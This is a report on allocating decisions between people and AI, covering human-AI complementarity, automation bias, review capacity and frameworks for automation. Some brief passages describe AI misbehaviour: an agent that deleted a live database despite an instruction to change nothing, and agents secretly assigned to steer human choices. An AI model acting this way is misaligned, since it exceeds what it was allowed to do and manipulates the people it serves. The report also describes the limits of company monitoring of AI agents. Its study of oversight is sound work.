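In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), fifteen people aged over 40 trained an AI agent to decide whether doctors should try to resuscitate them, then compared its choices with their own in five scenarios. The participants agreed with the agent 86.7 percent of the time. The paper cites research in which human proxies got patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases, although the two figures come from different kinds of test.

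A group of 15 volunteers can't show what the public wants. Some of them wanted a person to approve the agent's decisions, but six couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. For someone in that position, the alternative to a machine that has information about their views may be a stranger who doesn't know those views.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should give decision-making power to AI far more intelligent than humans. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing would be irrational or even unethical.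 They compare handing over authority to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are safer.

Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that, for decisions on which lives or safety depend, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

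Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He opposes AI governing society, but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*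 (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its report.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the expectation of a handover from humans to AI is common across the industry and calls it a "silent consensus". In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged the audience to reject the consensus.

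Despite their quarrel, the executives all say that people should remain in charge of society. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for cars, but many decisions involve both. A system that picks which benefit claims to investigate is completing a task, but the rule it follows is public policy. The comparison with self-driving cars also works only where people agree on what counts as a good result. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, but people disagree about how to divide public money.

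### Whether people and machines decide better together

Adding a person to a task that a machine does well may not improve the result. The main evidence for this is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

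People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The loss was mostly in tasks where people chose among fixed options, the kind of task this report is about. In tasks that involved creating content, the combination seemed to do slightly better than either alone, but that could have been chance.

It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns, with the same design and equally accurate AI:

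| Task | AI alone (% correct) | People alone (% correct) | People with AI (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 73 | 81 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. There is also an arithmetical reason. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

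e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

so review reduces the number of errors only if

c / f > (1 − e) / e

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the machine's mistakes. If the machine is wrong in 20 percent of cases, the review helps as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than 12.5 percent of its correct decisions. If the machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases, that limit falls to about 1 percent. The same reviewer can therefore be useful this year and harmful next year, simply because the machine has improved. (This counts all mistakes equally. As the broken-leg example showed, catching one disaster can justify many needless overrides.)

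A reviewer's c also depends on how much their mistakes differ from the machine's. A reviewer who finds the same cases difficult, for the same reasons, will approve most of the machine's errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how much human and machine errors must differ for working together to help, and reports that current models don't naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting tests.

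Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 mostly newer papers and found much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and people checked little of their work, so some of the details may be wrong.

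Trials with doctors fit this pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2025 trial found that doctors using GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, but not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctor did. Both orders improved diagnosis, but the doctor and AI together didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

One encouraging result in the 2026 meta-analysis is that combinations of people and AI did better when each had separate parts of the task than when both worked on the whole of it. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation, but it is evidence against the most common form of review, in which a person rechecks a decision the machine has already made.

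### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead someone to follow bad advice from the machine, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The experiment was designed to produce mistakes, so these figures probably overstate the problem in an ordinary clinic, but they show that expertise only partly protects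 readers from wrong suggestions.

Giving reviewers evidence to check can make their decisions worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI answer that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

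These numbers are small, and the AI corrected 110 answers while spoiling only 23. It may still have done better alone. It was right on about 88 percent of the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues give the necessary figures, but the physicians also answered other questions.

Automation bias isn't always this strong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found it in only about 7 percent of cases, and the pathologists were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when correcting it took extra work. An organisation could therefore improve its reviews a little by making it as easy to reject a recommendation as to approve it.

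### Green's case against review requirements

Green examined 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green makes two criticisms of the 41 documents.

People mostly can't do what policies requiring human oversight of algorithms expect of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. For example, judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

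The other criticism is that requiring human review makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing. Although the court worried about errors and bias, it allowed the scores largely because judges could use their discretion. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the scores, it should have kept them out of sentencing until they improved. In general, a government that thinks people will often need to override an algorithm should fix it or stop using it.

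This argument is strongest for systems that nobody would accept without a reviewer. It is less convincing for systems that usually work well but occasionally fail disastrously, as with the deleted database, because even an unreliable check can be worth having. Green also mentions an exception, a child-protection system in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The most useful lesson is that an organisation that relies on human review to make a system safe should have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

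### Genuine and token review

Regulators know that a person can be involved in a decision without making it. In guidance from 2020, which Green quotes, the UK Information Commissioner's Office warned that a decision can count as solely automated if a person has "rubberstamped" it. The guidance expected reviewers to have the authority and competence to override the system, to understand its output, and to weigh all the relevant information rather than the recommendation alone. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since written a similar test into law, under which a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

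Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts the duty on design. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

This is one of the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed.

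Both tests specify what a reviewer must be able to do, but not how many mistakes the reviewer must catch. Green notes that some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the machine as a sign of token review. Agreement is a poor measure because if a machine is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99 percent of the time. A reviewer who rejects one case in 20 at random will look more independent but do more harm, because almost all the rejected decisions will have been correct.

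A better way to check human review is to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how American airport security already does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. A benefits office could add 50 wrong decisions to a month's work. If staff approve 40 of them, the office learns much more than it would from knowing that staff agree with the machine 97 percent of the time. The test may slightly overstate how many mistakes reviewers usually catch, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

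### The time that review takes

Even a skilled reviewer needs time. Suppose a benefits office has a system that decides 10,000 cases a day, and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing every case would take 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 people on eight-hour days with no breaks. At 50,000 euros a year each, they would cost about 3.2 million euros a year.

If the office hires five reviewers instead and still has them look at every case, each case gets about 14 seconds. That may be enough to notice a missing signature, but not to read a letter from the applicant's doctor. Every decision still has a person's name on it, and the office can truthfully say that a person reviewed it.

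The office could use five people more honestly. At three minutes per case, they can properly review 800 cases a day. These could be those that are hardest for the machine, those with the most at stake, or a random sample.

### Deciding cases or setting the policy

Instead of reviewing every case, people can set the rule, check a random sample of its results and change the rule when they find a pattern of mistakes. To compare the two approaches, suppose the office's machine gets 2 percent of its cases wrong, or 200 a day, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes they look at.

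If 63 reviewers examine every case, they correct 100 mistakes a day. If they also wrongly overturn 0.5 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 49 new ones, leaving 149 mistakes a day. If five auditors instead check 800 random cases a day, and half of the machine's mistakes involve people with two employers, the auditors will find about 40 mistakes in five days. About 20 of these will involve two employers, so the auditors should notice the pattern. Correcting the rule removes 100 mistakes a day and adds no new ones if the correction is sound. The office then has fewer mistakes than under full review and needs less than a tenth of the checking staff.

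This depends on the mistakes having a common cause. If they don't, the auditors will correct about eight a day and leave 192 uncorrected. Auditing also doesn't help most of the people who get a wrong answer before the office corrects the rule, about 1,000 in that first week. That may be acceptable if the office can pay them the missing money later, but not if they have lost their homes.

The people who find a pattern of errors must also have the power to change the rule that causes it. Members of the Robodebt tribunal saw many cases where averaging did not prove the debt, but they could only cancel individual debts. So a small audit team that reports to whoever owns the rule may achieve more than many reviewers who can only correct individual cases. Reporting to the rule's owner also makes the people who chose the system accountable for it, as Green thinks they should be.

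None of this gives anyone a hearing. If people are owed a human judgment of their own case, auditing somebody else's doesn't provide it, and the office would need to keep some staff to judge the cases of those who ask.

### Which decisions AI companies reserve for people

AI companies face an extreme version of the capacity problem because they use large numbers of AI agents to develop new AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarised them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, reading them at that pace would take about two years, though people could presumably work faster in an emergency.

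People at these companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, and set the broad direction of research, but they do less of the other work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. Anthropic also reports that Claude's working sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person, so there is a strong incentive to automate more.

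Pistillo and colleagues say it is unclear which decisions the companies are committed to leaving to people, however capable AI becomes. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions", but hasn't said which. They recommend that companies disclose a list of the decisions they will leave to people, which could include starting large training runs, deploying models and shutting down agents. Such lists would help to settle the November dispute, because outsiders could compare what each company says about human control with the decisions it has promised to leave to people.

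A list of decisions reserved for people would guarantee only that a person gives the final approval. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence is hard to judge. They suggest testing executives in the same way as airport screeners, by mixing flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the executives reject.

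For some decisions, waiting for a person is dangerous. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't stop for another two and a half hours. Stopping an agent is usually easier to undo than what the agent might do in that time. It may therefore be better to let the monitoring software pause the agent automatically and leave the decision to restart it to a person.

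## How the criteria are combined, and what to do when they conflict

An AI agent that deletes old databases does well on three of the four criteria. The task is frequent, the conditions for a correct deletion seldom change, and the agent can truthfully report that it was clearing space on a server. It does badly only on reversibility. Whether a company should let the agent work alone therefore depends on how the company combines the criteria. It can place the decision on a chart with two axes, score each criterion and add up the points, or treat reversibility as a gate, meaning a criterion that can block full automation by itself.

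### Charts with two axes

*When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) maps decisions by predictability on the horizontal axis and cost per error on the vertical axis. Predictability means how much better than random the best current systems perform. A coin toss is at the far left, followed by long-term investing. Fraud detection and spam filtering are further right, and driving is at the far right because its physics is well understood.

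The more serious a decision's errors are, the more predictable the decision has to be before it suits a machine. On a graph with predictability on the horizontal axis and the seriousness of errors on the vertical, the boundary is an upward-sloping line called the "automation frontier", and decisions below it suit machines. In 2016 online advertising was below the line, but predicting diabetes was above it, because a missed case can lead to the loss of a limb and a false alarm to needless drugs or tests.

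Dhar draws the frontier without deriving it, but the expected-cost comparison from earlier produces one. Suppose an error costs the same amount L whoever makes it. Let S be what the machine saves on each decision in running costs, after its share of the fixed cost. The machine is then cheaper overall if

e_m < e_h + S/L

where e_m and e_h are the error rates of the machine and the person. If the person gets 3 percent wrong and the machine saves 4 euros per decision, the limits are:

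| Cost of one error (euros) | Machine is cheaper if its error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 40 | 13% |
| 400 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 3.1% |
| 400,000 | 3.001% |

On Dhar's axes this is a curve that gets steeper as it rises and becomes almost vertical near the person's error rate. Dhar draws a straight frontier and a convex one, and considers the convex one more stringent. The calculation supports the convex frontier. A fairly inaccurate machine can be worth using when errors cost little, but when they cost a great deal, the saving hardly matters and whichever of the person and the machine is more accurate should decide.

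This assumes that the machine's errors cost no more than the person's. If they cost twice as much because the machine repeats each one before anybody notices, its error rate must be below about 1.5 percent when errors are expensive.

The derivation also shows a problem with Dhar's horizontal axis, which compares the machine with chance when the relevant comparison is with a person. Long-term investing is near the left edge, but according to Dhar people typically do no better than random at it either, so giving it to a machine would lose very little accuracy.

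Better data can move a decision to the right on the map, and new regulation can move it up by making errors more expensive. Dhar suggests that laws limiting the liability of driverless cars could move driving down. Such laws would lower the manufacturer's costs, but they wouldn't make injuries any less harmful to the people who suffer them. If L includes losses to other people, as it should, these laws mostly change who bears them.

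A newer chart comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, published in June 2026, sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, meaning what happens if the answer is wrong. Its examples come from One NZ, a telecommunications company with more than 50 AI agents:

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One NZ |
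|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a person watches for patterns | Choosing customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within limits, and people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI proposes, and people choose | Drafting ideas for a campaign |
| Strategic | High | High | People decide with AI's analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

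The researchers developed the matrix from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how managers think about the problem, but they can't show whether the managers' companies allocate decisions well. The One NZ results are about speed and volume. For example, agents resolve more than 60 percent of the questions customers ask in its app, but MIT CISR doesn't report how often the answers are wrong.

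Each axis also combines properties that don't always occur together. MIT CISR describes low-risk decisions as having little impact and being reversible, so it's unclear where to place a trivial but permanent mistake or an expensive one that takes a minute to fix. The chart doesn't include explainability.

Deleting a database would probably count as "consequential" on the chart, since the task is well defined and a mistake is serious. People would then monitor the agent and deal with exceptions, but they couldn't step in quickly enough if the deletion takes nine seconds. One NZ itself didn't rely on the two axes alone. Its leaders also decided that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer, and used that constraint to decide which interactions needed a person.

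Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, charts decisions on two axes. One combines consequence and reversibility, and the other measures how well someone can verify the result independently. The chart requires a person to sign off on serious or hard-to-reverse decisions, even if verification is strong. On Dhar's map, by contrast, a sufficiently good machine can eventually take over any decision. Banks and insurers seem closer to Sisodia's position. Sisodia cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which 55 percent of financial firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous.

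### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government uses a score. Before a department automates an administrative decision, it must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The percentage of points determines the project's impact level, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the requirements for each level. Two of the most important are peer review and human involvement:

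| Impact level | Share of points | Peer review | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to none) | 0–25% | Not required | The system |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Required | The system |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Required | A person |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Required | A person |

The last column follows the directive as it stood before an amendment in June 2025. The required human involvement still increases with the level.

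In answering two of the questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a department says whether the impacts of the decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and whether they are likely to be brief, to last months, to last years or to be perpetual.

These answers seem to carry little weight. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an older version of the questionnaire, shows one point each for "reversible" and "brief". If the worst answers score four points each, changing both from best to worst would add six points, or less than 4 percent of the current total. That would raise the project's level only if it was already within six points of the boundary. The same assessment gave the system four points for connecting to other IT systems.

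The level depends weakly on what the decision does to people, as the point totals for whole groups of questions show without any assumption about single answers. All the impact questions are worth 52 points, fewer than the 55 for data questions. A project with the worst possible impacts and no other risks would score 31 percent, which is Level II. A project with no points for data could score at most 67 percent, too low for Level IV. These are extreme cases, because real projects score something in every group.

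An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page described impacts at the lowest level as reversible and brief, and those at the highest as irreversible and perpetual. The points used to assign a level don't guarantee that a system's impacts will fit that level's description. The officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

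Canada's employment insurance programme, for example, generates about 300,000 recalculations of people's benefits a year. The department trained a model to predict which ones would change nothing, so that it could close them and let officers concentrate on the rest. The project scored 30 points in the older assessment, 18 of them from questions about data, which put it at Level I.

The department acknowledged that the worst outcome was closing a claim when the person was due more money. It can correct that mistake if the person asks about the file or a random check finds it, so "reversible" is a defensible answer. But someone who doesn't know they are owed money is unlikely to ask. When the department explained its answers on reversibility and duration, it described the benefits of a smaller backlog but didn't discuss reversibility or duration.

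Two of the scoring rules make departments more likely to underestimate risk. One requires a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the lowest score, so an official who has no idea whether a decision can be undone would enter "reversible". Waghmare and Sufi's scheme for agents does the opposite and puts an unclassified tool in the most dangerous class. That default is much safer, particularly since organisations have incentives to underestimate risk when they have discretion, as *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) warns.

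The other rule lowers a project's risk score by 15 percent if it earns at least 80 percent of the points available for consultation, documentation and similar measures. A project with 90 risk points is at 53 percent, or Level III. The deduction brings it down to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, which is Level II. So a department could remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision partly by keeping good records, even if the harm is just as permanent.

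A broad questionnaire is still useful because it makes departments consider privacy, disability and appeals before they build anything, and they have to publish the results. The total score is a fair guide to how much scrutiny a whole project needs, but it is a poor way to find a single irreversible action within the project.

### Averages and gates

Suppose a company rates every decision from 1 to 5 on each criterion, where 5 is best for automation, and automates anything with an average of at least 3.5. Deleting a database gets 5 for repeatability, 5 for stability, 5 for explainability and 1 for reversibility. Its average is

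(5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4

so the company lets the agent delete databases alone. If the company instead requires at least 3 for reversibility whatever the other ratings are, the agent has to stop. The ratings are the same in both cases, and only the method of combining them differs.

The company could give reversibility more weight. If its weight is w and the other three criteria share the rest, the deletion scores 5 − 4w, which falls below 3.5 only when w is more than 37.5 percent. If a 1 for explainability or stability should also be enough to stop a decision from being automated, each of those criteria needs more than 37.5 percent too, which is impossible because the three weights would add up to more than 100 percent.

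Averaging also misrepresents expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. A high rating on another criterion doesn't cancel a catastrophic cost. High repeatability can even increase the expected loss, because an agent that deletes databases more often has more chances to delete the wrong one. A five-point scale also understates large differences. In the earlier example, a tested backup cut the loss from a wrongly deleted database from 2 million euros to 5,000, a factor of 400, but the best rating is only five times the worst.

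Averaging the ratings is fine when strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. A shop choosing which of 30 harmless office tasks to automate first could rank them by average rating and would lose very little if the order were slightly wrong.

Gates also have drawbacks. Each extra gate sends more decisions to people, who may not have time to review them properly. If each of four gates lets through 80 percent of decisions, and passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, only 41 percent get through all four. A small difference in a rating can also determine whether a decision passes a gate, and people disagree about reversibility ratings in particular. One person might give the deletion a 1 because the agent can't undo it, and another might give it a 3 because the hosting company probably has a copy.

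It helps to replace the rating with a yes-or-no question that someone can check, such as "Has anyone restored this database from its backup in the past month?" A manager who is keen to automate can't inflate the answer the way they could raise a rating from 1 to 3.

A rule that sends irreversible decisions to a person also needs a minimum size of loss. Otherwise a company would need a person to approve every newsletter, because a typo can't be recalled once the newsletter is sent. Ranking the criteria strictly has the same fault, but worse. If reversibility always comes first and the other criteria only break ties, a permanent but trivial mistake counts for more than an expensive one that takes a month to correct.

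### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, published in July, offers a more flexible set of rules for AI systems that write, defend and test software. It uses five criteria:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action does.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- Time-criticality is whether the action has to happen before a competent person could review it.
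- Verifiability is whether something independent of the acting model can check the result.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence the information the system acts on.

Ghanem calls reversibility "the single most important criterion", because being able to undo an error turns it into a cost. But the rules don't simply rank it first. In terms of the degrees of automation used earlier, they work roughly like this:

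| Most automation allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No review | Undoing is automatic and fast, harm is small, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
| Human veto, within limits set beforehand | One of those four conditions fails, or there is no time for review and the action is either reversible or verifiable |
| Human approval | Harm is large or hard to undo, and there is time for a proper review |
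| Advice | No independent check exists, and either harm is large or attackers could influence the information |

People always decide some things, such as what the software is supposed to do and how much remaining risk to accept.

Reversibility is therefore required only for the top row. An urgent action that nobody can undo may still go ahead without approval if something can verify it independently. Elsewhere Ghanem says the second row is for reversible actions, which doesn't quite fit this rule. The rule is better because waiting for approval can also do irreversible harm. If a server is sending out customers' medical records, nobody can recall the ones sent during the wait.

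Ghanem allows a live server to be isolated automatically, subject to a human veto, if somebody has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise requires a person's approval first. The same reasoning applies to databases. Ghanem recalls a 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The instruction did not prevent the deletion, but the company limited the damage by restoring the data from a snapshot.

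Verifiability is the most useful addition to the usual criteria, but a second AI model counts as an independent check only if it doesn't miss the same mistakes. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this:

ρ = P_esc / (P_emit × P_miss)

P_emit is how often the first model makes a mistake, P_miss is how often the checker misses planted mistakes that came from elsewhere, and P_esc is how often the first model makes a mistake that the checker then misses. If, for illustration, the first model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the checker misses 20 percent of planted mistakes, 2 percent of cases would contain an undetected mistake if the two failed independently. If the real figure is 6 percent, then ρ, the ratio of the real figure to the expected one, is 3, and the checker is missing 60 percent of the first model's mistakes. A company that knew only the 20 percent figure would greatly underestimate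 how many mistakes get through.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a longer list. It describes tasks by eleven characteristics, including complexity, criticality, uncertainty, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity, and gives deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task that needs stricter safeguards. The list is a good reminder of what to think about, but sorting tasks with it would need a rule for combining the characteristics, since even three possible ratings for each would give 177,147 combinations.

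The EU's AI Act treats reversibility as one factor among several. Article 7(2) lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a new use of AI to the high-risk category, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Under the Act, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights doesn't count as easily reversible. For example, if a benefits office wrongly stops someone's payments and the person goes without medicine, sending the money later wouldn't make the harm easily reversible.

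### Sorting the four decisions

The four example decisions show where an average and a more careful judgment differ. The ratings are rough, and someone else could reasonably move most of them by a point:

| Decision | Repeatability | Stability | Explainability | Reversibility | Average | Suggested degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a 40-euro refund | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Human handling of exceptions |
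| Refusing a consumer loan | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | Human approval |
| Deleting a database | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Human approval, or veto with safeguards |
| Closing a hospital ward | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 | Advice |

With a threshold of 3.5, using the average would automate the first three and would rank deleting a database as more suitable for automation than refusing a loan.

The refund decision is the easy one. The machine should pay ordinary claims automatically and send a person the unusual ones and any it would refuse, since a wrong refusal can cost the shop more than a wrong payment. The shop should also check a random sample of payments, in case customers learn which claims are paid automatically.

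For the loan, the bank can approve clear cases automatically but should have a loan officer approve refusals. This is affordable for a bank that decides 20,000 applications a year and refuses 30 percent, because it has 24 refusals each working day. At 20 minutes each, they take one officer eight hours. Before the officer reviews a refusal, the bank should send the applicant the reasons and the facts it used, so that the applicant can point out errors such as a mistyped income. If the bank plants mistakes as a test and the officer catches almost none, it would do better to have the officer examine only the refusals that applicants dispute.

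How much human review a database deletion needs depends on the safeguards in place. If nobody has tested the backup, a person who knows which systems use the database should approve the deletion. If the backup has been tested and there is a 48-hour delay, the agent can go ahead unless someone objects. If the agent is deleting a test copy that it made ten minutes ago, nobody needs to review it. A company that gives all database deletions the same rating will therefore get at least one of these three cases wrong.

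Averaging the criteria gives the right answer for the ward, but mainly because ward closures are rare. Better reasons to leave the decision to people are that it involves a choice between values and that the health authority has to answer for it. A machine can still estimate journey times and find options the directors missed. Irreversibility isn't a strong reason here, since keeping an unsafe ward open can also do permanent harm. If an infection breaks out at night, the manager on duty should be able to close the ward for a week without waiting for the board.

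These examples suggest an order for dealing with conflicts:

1. Look for the worst realistic outcome and find out whether anyone could undo it in time. If not, try to change that with a backup, a delay or a smaller trial before assigning a person to watch.
2. Check whether anyone is owed a reason or a hearing. High accuracy doesn't remove that obligation.
3. Compare the machine's errors with those of the person who would actually do the job, including on a busy afternoon.
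4. Use stability to decide how often to check the results, and volume to decide whether the machine is worth paying for.

The order matters because passing a later step doesn't make up for failing the first. A shop that would save a million euros a year by automating has a good reason to pay for a backup, but the saving doesn't make the backup unnecessary.

### Driving

Driving is a hard case for any rule that leaves irreversible decisions to people. A car can injure somebody permanently, and there is no time for a person to approve each turn of the wheel, so such a rule would keep driverless cars off the road.

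The evidence now points the other way. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but even if the true reduction were only half as large, giving the driving back to people, who also make irreversible mistakes, would cause more injuries.

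The record is weaker for rarer harms. Even if a fleet had no fatal crashes in 270 million miles, we could conclude only that its fatal crash rate was probably below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for American roads as a whole. An average is also a poor guide to unusual situations. Dhar predicted in 2016 that machines could learn to drive much more safely than people on average, but worried about how they would respond to situations they had never encountered.

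That worry was justified. Fortune also reported that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. But several cars made the same kind of mistake, as one would expect when they all run the same software, whereas one human driver misreading a closure is little evidence that the next driver will.

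California's response was quite sensible. It withdrew permission for one kind of road and let the cars keep running without drivers on city streets. Regulators could take time over that decision, and they can reverse it when Waymo has fixed the problem. The machine still makes the irreversible decisions that take fractions of a second, while people decide where it may drive.

The rule "irreversible means human" is therefore too simple. Two differences explain why it works for the database and fails for the car:

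- Waiting is cheap for the database, because old files can sit on a server for another day. A car in traffic has to do something, and stopping can be dangerous.
- Waymo has a long record to compare with human drivers. A company that has just installed an agent has no such record, and if a deletion goes wrong once in 10,000 jobs it will take years to build one.

A better rule is that a machine may make irreversible decisions only if people can quickly withdraw its permission and there is good evidence that, under the same conditions, it does less irreversible harm than whoever would otherwise decide. Waymo seems to meet that standard on city streets but hasn't yet met it on freeways.

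Ghanem's rules come close to this. Under them, a car could drive itself only if something independent could verify its driving, because there is no time for review and an injury can't be undone. But Ghanem excludes physical systems from the framework, because their actions often can't be reversed and consequence would need separate treatment.

### Testing the frameworks

None of these methods comes with much evidence that it works. Dhar based the map on experience building prediction systems, and MIT CISR used interviews. Ghanem's article reports no new experiment, and Sisodia calls the finance chart a synthesis.

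A useful framework would have to pass two tests. The first is whether different people sort the same decisions in the same way. In Waghmare and Sufi's review of their own registry, only about half the ratings matched, which is discouraging. Raw agreement can also overstate how consistently people apply a framework. Suppose two managers each sort 100 decisions into 50 to automate and 50 to leave to people, and agree on 70. They would have agreed on about 50 by chance, so they achieved only 20 of the 50 agreements possible beyond chance.

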